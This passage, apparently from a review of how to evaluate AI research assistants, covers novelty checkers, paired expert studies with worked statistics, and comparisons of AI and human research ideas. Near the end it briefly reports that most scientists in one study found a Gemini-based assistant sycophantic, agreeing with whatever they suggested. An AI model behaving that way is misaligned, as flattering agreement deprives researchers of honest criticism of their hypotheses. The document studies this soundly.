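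The second step seems to matter most. In a test on 58 ideas that were not novel, the full system correctly identified 90% as not novel. When the language model ranked papers by general relevance instead of by those four features, the system identified only 14%, although about eight of the ten papers were the same. Presumably the papers that only the full system selected often included the one showing that the idea was not new. Like the plagiarism test, this test included no novel ideas, so it doesn't show how often the system wrongly labels a novel idea as not novel.

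The checker agreed with the experts on 81% of 32 ideas of both kinds. With the instructions from the Si study's checker, applied to the same papers, agreement was 78%, a difference of one idea. The first checker had an advantage because the experts were two of the paper's authors, who had also labelled the examples it learned from.

The definition of novelty is also broad. An idea counts as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in its purpose, mechanism or method of evaluation, combines these in a unique way, or applies them in a new field. A familiar hypothesis with an unusual test would therefore count as novel.

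*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, tested the Idea Novelty Checker and The AI Scientist's checker on two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The test used machine learning papers that their reviewers had agreed were original, papers that their reviewers had agreed were unoriginal, and simple AI-generated ideas that the researchers assumed were unoriginal. Simply asking the same model for a verdict, in the cheapest set-up, beat both checkers by 8 to 29 points on a 100-point F1 scale. Part of the gap may arise because the test counted an idea as novel only if it was novel enough for a leading conference, which is a higher bar than differing in one respect.

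Giving models related papers helped only some of them, and it sometimes misled them. In one case, a model correctly judged a combination of two concepts novel, then dismissed it as a mere combination after seeing a separate paper on each concept. In another, a model correctly identified an idea as a mixture of familiar parts, then judged it novel because none of the retrieved papers contained the whole mixture. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) similarly reports that models given related work still tend not to judge ideas "not novel".

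This differs from the earlier Co-Scientist result, in which web search greatly lowered the novelty ratings of published ideas. Co-Scientist could find the papers that the ideas came from, whereas Sternlicht and colleagues allowed only papers from before each submission deadline. Search is good at catching a hypothesis that is already in print, but deciding whether a hypothesis goes far enough beyond the nearest papers takes judgement, which more papers don't necessarily improve. A checker may therefore be most useful if it shows an expert the ten closest papers and lets the expert decide.

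### Staying close to the sources

A hypothesis's background claims should have support in the literature, but the hypothesis itself shouldn't have too much. Suppose an assistant proposes that red clover sets 15% fewer seeds near lit lamps. If it could cite an experiment that had already found this, the hypothesis would look better grounded, but there would be little left to test. An assistant that developers reward only for well-supported statements may learn to repeat its sources.

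Several studies show signs that closer grounding in the literature can come with less novel or less helpful output. In the 2023 test of search engines, those with more accurate citations gave answers that people found less helpful, and Liu, Zhang and Liang suspect that these engines were copying from their sources. HypER was better grounded than the untrained model on the harder broken chains, but an automated check judged only 11 of its 26 hypotheses novel, compared with 20 of the untrained model's 27. Experts in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) found AI-generated research questions narrow or tied to their source papers.

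Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, measured both sides of the trade-off. They had GPT-4.1 propose general laws about AI research, either from memory alone or after reading up to 100 papers, with instructions to aim for either accuracy or novelty. Language models then compared each law's predictions with papers from the following six months, and judged whether a sample of the laws was new compared with about 70 related papers:

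| Aim | Source | Tested predictions that later papers supported | Laws that described a new effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Memory | 88% | 69% |
| Accuracy | Papers | 90% | 36% |
| Novelty | Memory | 34% | 99% |
| Novelty | Papers | 61% | 90% |

When the aim was accuracy, reading the papers made the laws much less novel and hardly more accurate. When the aim was novelty, reading them nearly doubled the share of supported predictions and reduced novelty only slightly. That suggests assistants should read widely but still be told to go beyond what they read. The evidence is thin, though, because later papers had tested only 34 of the novel laws from memory and 121 of those from papers. Jansen and colleagues also note that a law counted as novel if it was missing from the retrieved papers. Some of the laws from memory may have come from papers that the search didn't find.

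## What can a small paired study with domain experts show?

Expert ratings can show whether an assistant proposes better hypotheses than a simpler tool would, which a literature check can't. But specialists are scarce, so many teams have only five to twenty. A paired design, in which every expert rates both systems, makes the best use of so few raters. With eight experts, it can detect a large difference between the systems but will often miss a small one.

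### Setting up the comparison

Suppose a team wants to know whether its assistant proposes more novel hypotheses about ecology than the underlying language model does on its own. The team and its results are invented. It recruits eight ecologists and asks each for an open question from their own research, such as why red clover sets fewer seeds in towns. Experts know their own questions well but are not always impartial about them. The team fixes each question's wording in advance and gives both systems the same text. In the Co-Scientist evaluation, the experts' questions also shared one format, with a title, goals, preferences and limits on the experimental techniques.

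The baseline should have everything the assistant has except the features being tested. If the assistant can search the web and the baseline can't, a higher novelty score for the assistant may only show that searching helps. Each system also has to choose its own best hypothesis for each question, because if the developers choose, the study partly measures their taste.

Next, the team matches format and length. In sample ideas from Chen and colleagues' blind comparisons, the systems that experts ranked highly gave formulas, algorithms and experimental plans, while the low-ranked ones gave little detail. Detail can be a merit, but it can also make an ordinary idea look impressive. The team could ask both systems for a hypothesis, a mechanism, a prediction and a test in at most 250 words. That is fairer to the baseline, but it hides any advantage the assistant has in working out a longer plan.

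The team then removes the systems' names. Four experts read the assistant's hypothesis first and the other four read the baseline's first, which is known as counterbalancing. If experts give half a point more to whichever hypothesis they read second, each system gains that half point four times and the effect cancels out. Tossing a coin to set each expert's reading order is less reliable in a small study, because eight tosses split evenly only 27% of the time.

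Before any expert sees a hypothesis, the team also writes down the scales, the main outcome, the statistical test and the grounds for excluding a rating. Otherwise it could try five scales and report only the one that favored the assistant. The ecology team chooses novelty as its main outcome, rated from 1 to 5 with every point defined, and decides that half a point is the smallest difference that would matter. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) has a publicly registered analysis plan and lists the later changes to it, so readers can tell which analyses were planned.

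### Carry-over, guessing and friendly experts

Carry-over is the effect that one hypothesis has on an expert's judgement of the next. Counterbalancing cancels it only if it is equally strong in both directions. Suppose the assistant's proposed test is so thorough that experts who read it first find the baseline's test thin and take a point off its score, while reading the baseline first has no effect on the assistant's score. If experts who each read only one hypothesis would have put the assistant ahead by 0.5, those who read the assistant's hypothesis first will put it ahead by 1.5 and the others by 0.5. The average lead is 1.0, twice what it would be without carry-over.

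The team can check for this by comparing the two groups, but with four people in each, it would notice only a very large difference. Leaving a week between the two ratings should weaken the effect. Alternatively, experts can read both hypotheses before scoring either. This puts them all in the same position, but makes their scores more of a direct comparison than two separate judgements.

Experts may also recognise the assistant from its style. In *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026), ten experts rated five AI-written papers and 15 human ones. The team had removed the human papers' templates, fonts and layouts, but the wording could still reveal the source. *IdeaTaste* (2026) describes a questionnaire that checks for this by asking reviewers whether each text is a real paper or an AI proposal, or whether they can't tell. Half of its 192 texts are AI proposals, so always guessing "human"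 would be right about half the time, whereas it would have been right 75% of the time in the medical study. The questionnaire also never shows a reviewer both an AI proposal and the published paper it resembles, because the reviewer might start ranking one against the other, but this loses some of the benefit of pairing.

The ecology team could ask its experts to guess which hypothesis came from the assistant. If they guessed at random, seven or more of the eight would be right only about 3.5% of the time. But a high success rate wouldn't prove that the experts recognized the assistant's style, since they may assume that the better hypothesis came from the assistant. The team should also ask them why they made each guess.

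Recruitment is harder to fix. Developers tend to ask people they know, who may want the project to succeed. The theory-building study recruited its 13 professors through the research team's networks and offered contributors authorship. *ResearchCube* (2026), which studied 11 students using an idea-generation tool, recruited partly through participants' recommendations. Sengupta and colleagues at least made sure none of their five professors was an author of the paper.

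Blinding protects against favouritism when it works, but not against preferences that raters share with the developers. If all eight ecologists trained in the same two laboratories as the developers, they may value the kind of hypothesis the developers built the assistant to produce, while ecologists elsewhere may not. Recruiting through a professional society would help, as would reporting how many people declined.

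### A worked example

The eight ecologists return these novelty scores:

| Expert | Assistant | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Mean | 4.000 | 3.125 | 0.875 |

The assistant is ahead by 0.875 points on average. To judge how much of that could be luck, the team works out how much the differences vary from expert to expert. Their standard deviation is 0.641. Dividing by the square root of the number of experts gives the standard error of the mean difference:

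$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{s_D}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.641}{\sqrt{8}} = 0.23, \qquad t = \frac{0.875}{0.227} = 3.86$$

The *t* value is the number of standard errors between the result and zero. With eight experts, a *t* of 3.86 corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.006. If experts in general saw no difference in novelty between the systems, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur in about six of every thousand such studies. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 1.41 points, so the assistant is very probably ahead, but its lead could be smaller than the half point the team cared about.

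If the team had ignored the pairing and treated the 16 scores as coming from 16 different experts, the mean difference would have been the same, but the standard error would have been 0.40 and *t* would have been 2.20. The *p*-value would have risen to 0.045, and the confidence interval would have run from 0.02 to 1.73.

The reason is in the formula for the variance of a difference, where *A* and *B* are an expert's scores for the assistant and the baseline:

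$$\text{Var}(D) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance measures how far the two scores rise and fall together. Here they do so quite strongly. Experts 3 and 8 gave both systems high scores, perhaps because they are generous or because their questions leave room for new ideas, and expert 6 gave both systems low ones. With the numbers filled in,

$$0.411 = 0.571 + 0.696 - 2 \times 0.429$$

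An unpaired analysis leaves out the last term, so its variance is 1.268, about three times the paired variance. With separate groups, the team would need about 25 experts per system, or 50 in all, to match the paired study's precision.

Pairing doesn't improve precision if the covariance is zero, and it reduces precision if the covariance is negative. The covariance can be negative when experts rank the systems, because a better rank for one means a worse rank for another. Negative covariance is unusual with ordinary scores, since strict experts tend to give every system lower scores.

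### Tests that don't assume a bell curve

The *t*-test assumes that the differences roughly follow a bell curve, which nobody can verify from eight whole numbers. Two other tests do not make this assumption.

The sign test counts only who preferred what. Six ecologists scored the assistant higher, none scored the baseline higher, and two gave equal scores and drop out. If each of the six had been equally likely to prefer either system, the probability that all six would agree is

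$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 = 0.031$$

where the 2 is there because they could have agreed on either system.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also accounts for the size of the differences. It ranks them from smallest to largest, ignoring their direction, then adds up the ranks favouring each system. An expert who strongly preferred the baseline would therefore count for more than one who slightly preferred it. Here nobody preferred the baseline, so its total is zero and the test also gives a p-value of 0.031.

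Both tests have a floor, which depends on how many experts expressed a preference:

| Experts with a preference | Smallest possible two-sided *p* |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.002 |

A study with five experts can't reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05, even if all five rate the assistant far higher. The ecology study narrowly avoided this problem. If one more expert had given equal scores, its *p*-value would have been 0.0625. A *t*-test on five experts can give a smaller *p*-value, but only by assuming that the differences in scores are normally distributed. A team that can recruit only five experts would do better to report all five pairs of scores than to argue about significance.

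### Several scales, and how many experts

If the ecologists also score specificity, feasibility and impact, the assistant could score higher by luck on any of the four scales. With a significance threshold of 0.05 on each scale, the chance of at least one false positive is 19% if the scales are independent, and somewhat less if they are positively correlated.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/4 = 0.0125 for four scales. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Suppose the four *p*-values are 0.006, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.400. Three would be significant without a correction, but only the first is significant under Holm's method, because the second is above 0.05/3 = 0.0167 and testing stops there.

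Correcting for multiple comparisons can make a significant result impossible in a very small study. With six experts, the p-value from a sign test can't go below 0.031, but a correction for even two scales requires 0.025. Naming one main outcome in advance avoids the problem, because that outcome needs no correction and the team can present the others as exploratory. In *IdeaSynth* (2024), a study of an idea-development tool, the team took a middle course by picking four measures from a long survey and testing them jointly. The joint test was significant, which shows that the two tools differed on at least one of the four measures, but not which.

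The number of experts a study needs depends on the standardised difference *d*, the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 0.05 level, a good approximation is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} + 2$$

This gives about 15 experts for a *d* of 0.8, 34 for 0.5, and roughly 200 for 0.2. If the ecologists' standard deviation of 0.64 is typical, half a point on the scale is a *d* of about 0.8, so the team should have recruited 15 experts. But a standard deviation estimated from eight experts is imprecise. The true value could plausibly be 1.3, in which case the team would need about 55 experts.

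A study that is too small also tends to exaggerate the differences it finds. With eight experts and a standard deviation of 0.64, the mean difference has to be at least about 0.54 points to be significant. If the assistant's real advantage is 0.3, the study will usually find no significant difference, and any significant advantage it does find will be overstated by about 80% or more. So a team planning a larger study shouldn't assume the difference will be 0.875, as it was in the pilot.

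### Eighty ratings from eight experts

Experts are hard to find, so a team may ask each one to rate more hypotheses, but ratings from the same expert are not independent. If eight ecologists each compare ten pairs, one who likes the assistant's way of framing a mechanism will probably like it in all ten. A *t*-test that treats the 80 differences as independent will therefore tend to produce a *p*-value that is too small.

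If ρ is the correlation between two differences from the same expert, and each of *n* experts rates *m* pairs, the effective number of independent differences is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With eight experts, ten pairs each and a ρ of 0.4, the effective sample size is about 17 instead of 80. Even a thousand pairs each would not raise it above 20, because more pairs give a more precise measure of each expert's opinion but no information about what other experts would think.

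The simplest correct analysis averages each expert's ten differences and runs the test on the eight averages. A mixed model, which estimates how much experts differ from one another and allows for it, makes fuller use of the data. *IdeaTaste* plans to use one, with a random effect for each reviewer. The analysis also needs to account for differences between questions. In *Evolving Idea Graphs with Learnable Edits-and-Commits for Multi-Agent Scientific Ideation* (2026), 12 reviewers judged 24 packets, each with one proposal from every method on the same task. Ratings in that study can be similar because they come from the same reviewer or the same packet.

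*LitPivot* (2026) reports 30 paired judgements from just two experts and five research ideas. Each idea was split into a problem, a contribution and an evaluation plan, so each expert judged 15 items. They compared feedback from a new tool with feedback from the IdeaSynth system, without knowing which was which. On a seven-point scale, one expert rated the new tool's suggestions 1.87 points higher on average and the other 2.00 points higher. The difference was significant for each expert, and pooling their judgements gave a *p*-value below 0.0001.

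That *p*-value is too small, because the 30 judgements come from two people and five ideas. Averaging the scores for each idea would have left five differences, and the Wilcoxon test could not then have given a *p*-value below 0.0625. It is more convincing that both experts separately gave the tool an advantage of about two points, even though they hardly agreed on which individual items were good (Krippendorff's alpha was between −0.33 and 0.11). They agreed less about the tool's assessments of strengths and weaknesses, which one expert favoured by 1.93 points and the other by a non-significant 0.80.

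The same problem affects the pilots that Chen and colleagues ran in biology and physics. In each field, four experts made about 50 comparisons apiece, or about 200 in total. That is enough to learn what those four people prefer, but a two-sided sign test on four experts can't give a p-value below 0.125.

### Co-Scientist's 11 goals

Experts evaluated Co-Scientist on 11 of the 15 research goals that seven biomedical researchers had written. The expert who wrote each goal ranked the answers of Co-Scientist and three other models from 1 (best) to 4, and scored their novelty and impact. Gottweis and colleagues report that Co-Scientist had the best average on all three measures, with 3.64 out of 5 for novelty, 3.09 for impact and 2.36 for rank.

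Co-Scientist's average rank was only slightly better than chance, even though it was the "most preferred" system. Four systems ranked at random would each average 2.5, and Co-Scientist averaged 2.36. Its ranks over the 11 goals add up to 26, compared with an expected 27.5. If the experts had ranked at random, any given system would have done at least this well about 40% of the time.

Even that makes the result look better than it is, because if another system had won, its average rank would have been reported instead. If the experts had ranked the four systems at random, without ties, the best system's average rank would be 2.36 or better about 98% of the time, and typically about 2.1. The experts' rankings are therefore consistent with no difference between the four systems.

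The novelty and impact scores may be stronger evidence, but readers can't tell from the published average for each system. They would need the difference between two systems on each goal. The error bars in the published chart show "probable errors", which is unusual. In the ordinary sense of the term, a probable error covers the middle 50% of likely values, so a 95% interval would be almost three times as wide.

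The 11 sets of scores are not independent either. At most seven people supplied them, so at least one expert must have rated more than one goal. If each expert's ratings agreed perfectly across goals, the study would have no more than seven independent results. Gottweis and colleagues say the evaluation is too small for reliable conclusions, and these figures support that. But a study of this size could easily have missed a moderate advantage, so the results don't show that Co-Scientist is no better than the other models.

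### Six experts and five workflows

*Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* publishes enough detail to rebuild most of the paired differences. Each of the six experts rated one proposal from each of five ways of prompting language models. The simplest workflow had a model criticise and revise its own draft ("reflection"). Another imitated Co-Scientist's debates between agents. Their novelty scores, from 0 to 5, were:

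| Field | Reflection | Co-Scientist-style | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and technology | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Multi-agent systems | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Biotechnology | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Climate | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Industry (two experts) | 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Mean of six experts | 2.17 | 4.17 | 2.00 |

The paper describes each cell of this table as the average of six ratings, but the study collected only 30 ratings, far too few for that. The overall means are correct only if one expert rated each field and two rated industry.

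A gap of two points that appears in every field is good evidence that these experts found the reflection proposals less novel. If both industry experts shared the preference, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.031, the lowest possible with six people. Five workflows make ten possible comparisons, and no sign test result from six experts could remain significant after a correction for ten, but the size and consistency of the gap are still some evidence.

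The study can't rank the better workflows. The Co-Scientist-style workflow and one based on Gemini 3 Pro both averaged 4.17. OpenAI's Deep Research averaged 3.83, a difference of only two points in total across all six experts. The abstract reports the top score of 4.17 for "decomposition-based and long-context workflows", but Deep Research is the decomposition-based one, so the abstract mistakenly gives it the Co-Scientist-style workflow's score.

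The paper also presents differences between fields as a central finding, with novelty averaging 4.0 in climate science and 3.2 in biotechnology. Pairing doesn't correct for differences between raters in this comparison, because just one person rated the climate proposals and another rated the biotechnology proposals. The biotechnologist may have been stricter.

### When experts use the tool themselves

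If participants work with an assistant instead of rating its output, they need a different question for each tool, as explained earlier. In a rating study, both systems answer the same question from each ecologist, so it doesn't matter if one ecologist's question is further along than another's. In a study of tool use, a participant might bring a nearly finished project to the first tool and a vague notion to the second. The IdeaSynth study therefore assigned two broad topics instead of letting participants use their own projects. It counterbalanced the tools and the topics separately for its 12 researchers in human-computer interaction and its eight in language processing.

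In *Perspectra* (2025), 18 participants entered their own research ideas, and the team scored each proposal before and after the session and analysed the improvement. This accounts for different starting points, although a rough proposal is probably easier to improve than a polished one. Letting participants use their own ideas also seems more natural, because people are likely to work harder on an idea they care about. But four of the 18 were undergraduates, so the results don't come entirely from experienced researchers.

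Radensky, Siangliulue and colleagues (2024) compared Scideator, an idea-generation tool, with a simpler tool running on the same language model. Scideator breaks papers into purposes, mechanisms and evaluations, which the user can recombine. Twenty-two computer scientists spent 20 minutes with each tool on assigned topics. On a 100-point index of support for creativity, Scideator's median score was 70.5 and the simpler tool's was 61.0, a significant difference.

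However, participants gave similar ratings to their two favourite ideas from each tool. They rated Scideator's ideas as slightly more novel, by a median of half a point out of seven. They typically saw no difference in feasibility, specificity or imaginativeness, and rated the baseline's ideas slightly higher for impact. Participants seem to have had a better experience with Scideator without thinking that it led to better ideas. They were also rating their own ideas and knew which tool they had used, so they might have favoured the new tool out of politeness.

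Scideator and the baseline used the same language model, but Scideator also retrieved extra papers, while the baseline used only the three that participants started with. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of recombining parts of papers, although Radensky and colleagues argue that it does. Nine of the 22 participants wanted to add more papers to the baseline or felt limited by the three. A baseline with the same retrieval would have been a fairer test.

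Outside experts who don't know which tool produced an idea would provide better evidence of its quality. In LitPivot's second study, 17 researchers developed one idea with the new tool and one with a simpler question-answering tool. Two raters then judged how well each final idea used the literature, without knowing which tool the researcher had used. But both raters had co-written the paper and might have recognised the kind of argument their own system encourages.

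Some comparisons go wrong because the two conditions are measured differently. *Dr. Claw* (2026) gave seven doctoral researchers three weeks to get used to a new research tool, then logged their work with it as it happened. But the participants reported from memory how long their work took without AI or with ordinary chatbots. A difference in speed could therefore come from practice or faulty recall. In *HALO* (2026), ten drug-discovery experts pressed a button whenever they had a promising new idea, averaging 1.8 presses in a half-hour session. Only the new tool had the button, so there is no matching count for the comparison tool. The HALO team plans to record these moments in both conditions next time.

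### What small studies are good at

Small studies are good at finding faults. If a fault shows up for a proportion *q* of experts, the chance that at least one of *n* experts runs into it is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If a fault affects 30% of users, there is a 94% chance that at least one of eight experts will encounter it. If it affects 10%, the chance is 57%. A fault that none of the eight reports could still affect up to about 31% of users, so finding no faults in a small study is weak evidence that an assistant is safe to rely on.

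Small paired studies are also good for collecting the reasons behind participants' ratings and finding problems the ratings don't show. IdeaSynth's users rated their mental effort about the same for both tools, at 4.35 and 4.55 out of 7, but in interviews four of the 20 complained about the density of the display, and one found the number of suggestions "a bit overwhelming". In the six-expert study, written comments explained some of the low scores. Some proposals were off topic, and some in climate science and biotechnology didn't adequately account for how scientists in those fields run experiments.

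Close observation can reveal patterns that a rating form doesn't cover. In the HALO study, participants asked the AI for new molecules about nine times on average before their first promising idea and 1.4 times afterwards. One explained that another request "would feel like I had to start over". Ten people are too few to establish how common this is among drug researchers, but the developers could still respond with a specific change, such as letting users refine an idea without generating a new set of molecules.

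## How do AI hypotheses compare with those of researchers, with and without the assistant?

Comparing AI systems with scientists requires hypotheses or research ideas from people, which are slow and expensive to collect. The 2024 study by Si and colleagues was an early and unusually careful attempt. Its AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, so the scores don't show how current models perform, but the design is still worth copying.

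### Forty-nine researchers and one AI system

Si and colleagues recruited 49 researchers in language processing, mostly doctoral students, and paid each of them $300 to write one research idea within ten days. The five researchers with the best-rated ideas earned another $1,000. All the ideas were about new ways of prompting language models. Each researcher chose one of seven topics, such as factuality or mathematics, and the AI system then supplied an idea on the same topic. Without this matching, reviewers might have preferred one side only because it had picked more exciting topics.

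The researchers and the AI system received the same instructions, example and template, which had fields for the problem, motivation, method, step-by-step experiment plan and fallback plan. A language model then rewrote every idea in a common style, and Si checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI and human ideas apart were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

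The AI system searched for relevant papers, drafted 4,000 short ideas on each topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. One group of 49 AI ideas came from the top of that ranking. Si chose another group of 49 by hand from the same pool. The two groups shared 17 ideas.

Seventy-nine researchers then wrote 298 blind reviews, spending about half an hour on each. Twenty-four of them had also written an idea, but nobody reviewed their own. The average scores, from 1 to 10, were:

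| Quality | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by AI | AI ideas, chosen by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas scored 0.8 points higher for novelty, a moderate lead given how much the scores varied. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random review of an AI idea would have a higher novelty score than a random review of a human idea about five times in eight.

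Si and colleagues analysed the novelty scores in three ways, because reviews of the same idea, or by the same person, are not independent:

- *By review.* They compared all 109 reviews of the AI-ranked ideas with all 119 reviews of the human ideas. The difference was 0.80 points (*p* < 0.01), but this treats two reviews of one idea as if they concerned different ideas.
- *By idea.* They averaged each idea's reviews first, which left 49 scores on each side. The AI ideas averaged 5.62 and the human ideas 4.86 (*p* = 0.03).
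- *By reviewer.* For each of the 70 reviewers who had rated both kinds, they subtracted the person's average score for human ideas from their average for AI ideas. The mean difference was 0.94 (*p* < 0.01). This is a paired analysis.

A mixed model also supported the conclusion. The AI-ranked ideas had no reliable advantage on any other measure. Their lead in excitement was significant when each review or each reviewer was treated as a data point, but not when each idea was, and their overall scores did not differ significantly from those of the human ideas.

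### Was the comparison fair?

The researchers probably did not submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 came up with theirs on the spot, and on average the researchers placed their submission in the top 43% of the ideas they had worked on in the past. The AI ideas were selected much more strictly. About 200 distinct ideas per topic remained after the system removed duplicates, and reviewers saw only the 4 to 11 it ranked highest, roughly the top 2% to 6%.

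It is reasonable to compare the best of thousands of AI ideas with a single idea from a researcher if the question is what a scientist can get by next week, because in that time a colleague can offer one idea and a machine can generate thousands. But the result can't show that AI ideas are more novel than the ones researchers choose to spend a year on. To test that, Si and colleagues planned to compare AI ideas with papers accepted at a conference in late 2024. They stored AI ideas on 23 topics that July, before anyone knew which papers would be accepted.

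The AI ideas were also longer, averaging 1,186 words against 902 for the human ideas. Rewriting all the ideas in a common style did not remove this difference, and extra detail may make an idea look more original than it is. But the extra words did not always help, and reviewers often complained that AI ideas were vague about how to carry out the method. Many human and AI ideas were of similar length, so comparing only those would be a simple way to check whether length affected the originality ratings.

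Evidence from social science strengthens the worry. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, blinded raters judged AI theories better than human ones. The AI theories had more causal paths and hidden variables, but this added complexity was not associated with more accurate predictions. The human scientists' simpler theories predicted more efficiently.

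Reviewers can also mistake an old idea for a new one. Gupta and Pruthi traced the AI proposal "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification" step by step to a 2023 paper. Reviewers in the Si study gave it an average overall score of 6, well above the average for either the human or the AI ideas.

The 2024 system could probably write proposals that seemed more novel than those researchers wrote at short notice. Reviewers often disagreed about individual ideas, however, and the AI ideas lost their lead when researchers carried some of them out.

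### Researchers who use a language model

Researchers can also select from an AI's ideas, and there is a first hint of what their judgment adds. The AI ideas that Si picked by hand scored 5.34 overall, compared with 4.85 for those the system picked, a larger gap than the one between the system's picks and the human ideas. The difference could be partly luck, and it depends on one person's taste, but choosing well from a long list may be a large part of what a researcher contributes.

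Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a closer collaboration in ophthalmology in *Can large language models help young researchers develop new clinical research ideas?* (*The Lancet Digital Health*). Three young researchers worked without AI in one arm, and three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2) worked alone in another. In the third, assisted arm, researchers first wrote their own ideas and then improved them with a language model of their choice.

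Each participant proposed five ideas on a given topic and five after reading a paper, and each arm then produced five more through group discussion. That makes 35 ideas per arm. Fifteen experts from around the world scored them on a 10-point scale without knowing where they came from:

| Task | Researchers alone | Language models alone | Researchers with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas on a given topic | 4.5 | 5.1 | 6.2 |
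| Ideas after reading a paper | 6.4 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Group discussion of a topic | 6.6 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| All ideas | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.7 |

Overall, assisted researchers scored one point higher than unassisted ones (*p* < 0.0001), while language models alone did about as well as researchers alone. The blinding seems to have worked, because the experts correctly guessed which arm an idea came from only about 39% of the time (kappa = 0.09), compared with 33% expected by chance.

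The small *p*-value comes from having many ideas and ratings, which can't make up for having only three researchers. Even if all three had done better with a language model, a two-sided sign test on three people could not give a *p*-value below 0.25. The assisted researchers may also have done better because they were more skilled, if they were different people from the unassisted ones, or because they had practiced, if they were the same people.

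The assisted researchers also had an extra step in which they revised their ideas, and people usually improve a draft when they revise it, with or without AI. No group in the study revised its ideas without the assistant for the same length of time, so the one-point gain combines the effect of the language model with the effect of revision.

The group discussions fit this explanation. Without the language model, researchers scored 4.5 when they worked on a topic individually and 6.6 when they discussed one in groups of three. Individuals with the model scored 6.2, so having two colleagues went with a larger improvement than having the model. The model may have had little left to add once colleagues had questioned and improved an idea. However, each arm produced only five ideas in the group task, so the ophthalmology study could easily have missed a half-point gain from adding the model to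 the discussions. Groups should also do better than individuals because three people share the work of writing five ideas.

### Does the first draft set the direction?

The assisted ophthalmologists wrote down their own ideas before consulting a language model. This order gives some protection against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one saw first. A researcher who starts from the assistant's five hypotheses may improve one of them instead of thinking of a new one.

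Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, studied a project that worked in the opposite order. Thirteen climate scientists used an assistant built on Google's Gemini to write a report on the stability of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of ocean currents that carries heat across the Atlantic. They were assessing existing evidence, not proposing hypotheses, but the project raises the same question about first drafts. The assistant wrote an outline, which the scientists edited. It then expanded the outline into a full draft, which they revised over the next weeks.

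Buck and colleagues matched the sentences of the draft with those of the final report and calculated two figures:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{draft sentences with a match in the final report}}{\text{all draft sentences}} = \frac{123}{131} = 93.9\%$$

$$\text{intervention} = \frac{\text{final sentences with no match in the draft}}{\text{all final sentences}} = \frac{168}{288} = 58.3\%$$

They conclude that the scientists kept most of the AI's content and contributed most of the final report. Both figures need some care because two sentences count as a match if they express the same theme, even if they disagree about it. In one matched pair, the draft recommended refining the statistical warning signs of a collapse, and the final report recommended moving beyond purely statistical ones. A high retention rate therefore doesn't mean that the scientists agreed with the draft.

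The intervention figure counts everything that was not in the first draft as the scientists' work. But the AI wrote about 80% of the revisions at the scientists' request, so some of the 58.3% attributed to the scientists is AI text. Gemini estimated that AI contributed about a quarter of the revised content. Buck and colleagues treat this estimate as exploratory because it is hard to check.

The scientists removed the draft's claim of "full scientific consensus" that the circulation is weakening, and lowered its confidence that humans are the cause from medium to low. They also added evidence, which the draft had missed, that the circulation has been more stable than researchers used to think.

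Anchoring could still have affected which subjects the report covered. 81 of the 82 sentences in the AI's outline had a match in the outline that the scientists approved. That may be because the AI's outline was good, or because people find it easier to correct a list of questions than to notice a missing one. When asked whether the draft had anchored them, four scientists agreed, three disagreed and six were neutral. Buck and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, but people are bad at judging whether they have been anchored. No comparison group wrote an outline from a blank page, so we can't tell from the study what the scientists would have covered without the AI.

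The scientists also influenced the assistant. Eight of the 13 noticed that it was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with whatever they suggested. A scientist who hopes the assistant will find the flaw in a favourite hypothesis may get an endorsement instead.

### Separating the tool's contribution from the person's

A better study would compare the assistant with an equal amount of extra work. Suppose that 12 ophthalmologists each receive two research questions of similar difficulty. For each question, they spend 30 minutes writing a hypothesis alone and save it. They then have another 30 minutes to improve it, using the assistant for one question and their usual search tools for the other. Blind raters score all 48 versions in random order. The results might look like this:

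| Tools for the second half-hour | First version | Final version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual tools | 5.0 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| Assistant | 5.1 | 6.2 | 1.1 |

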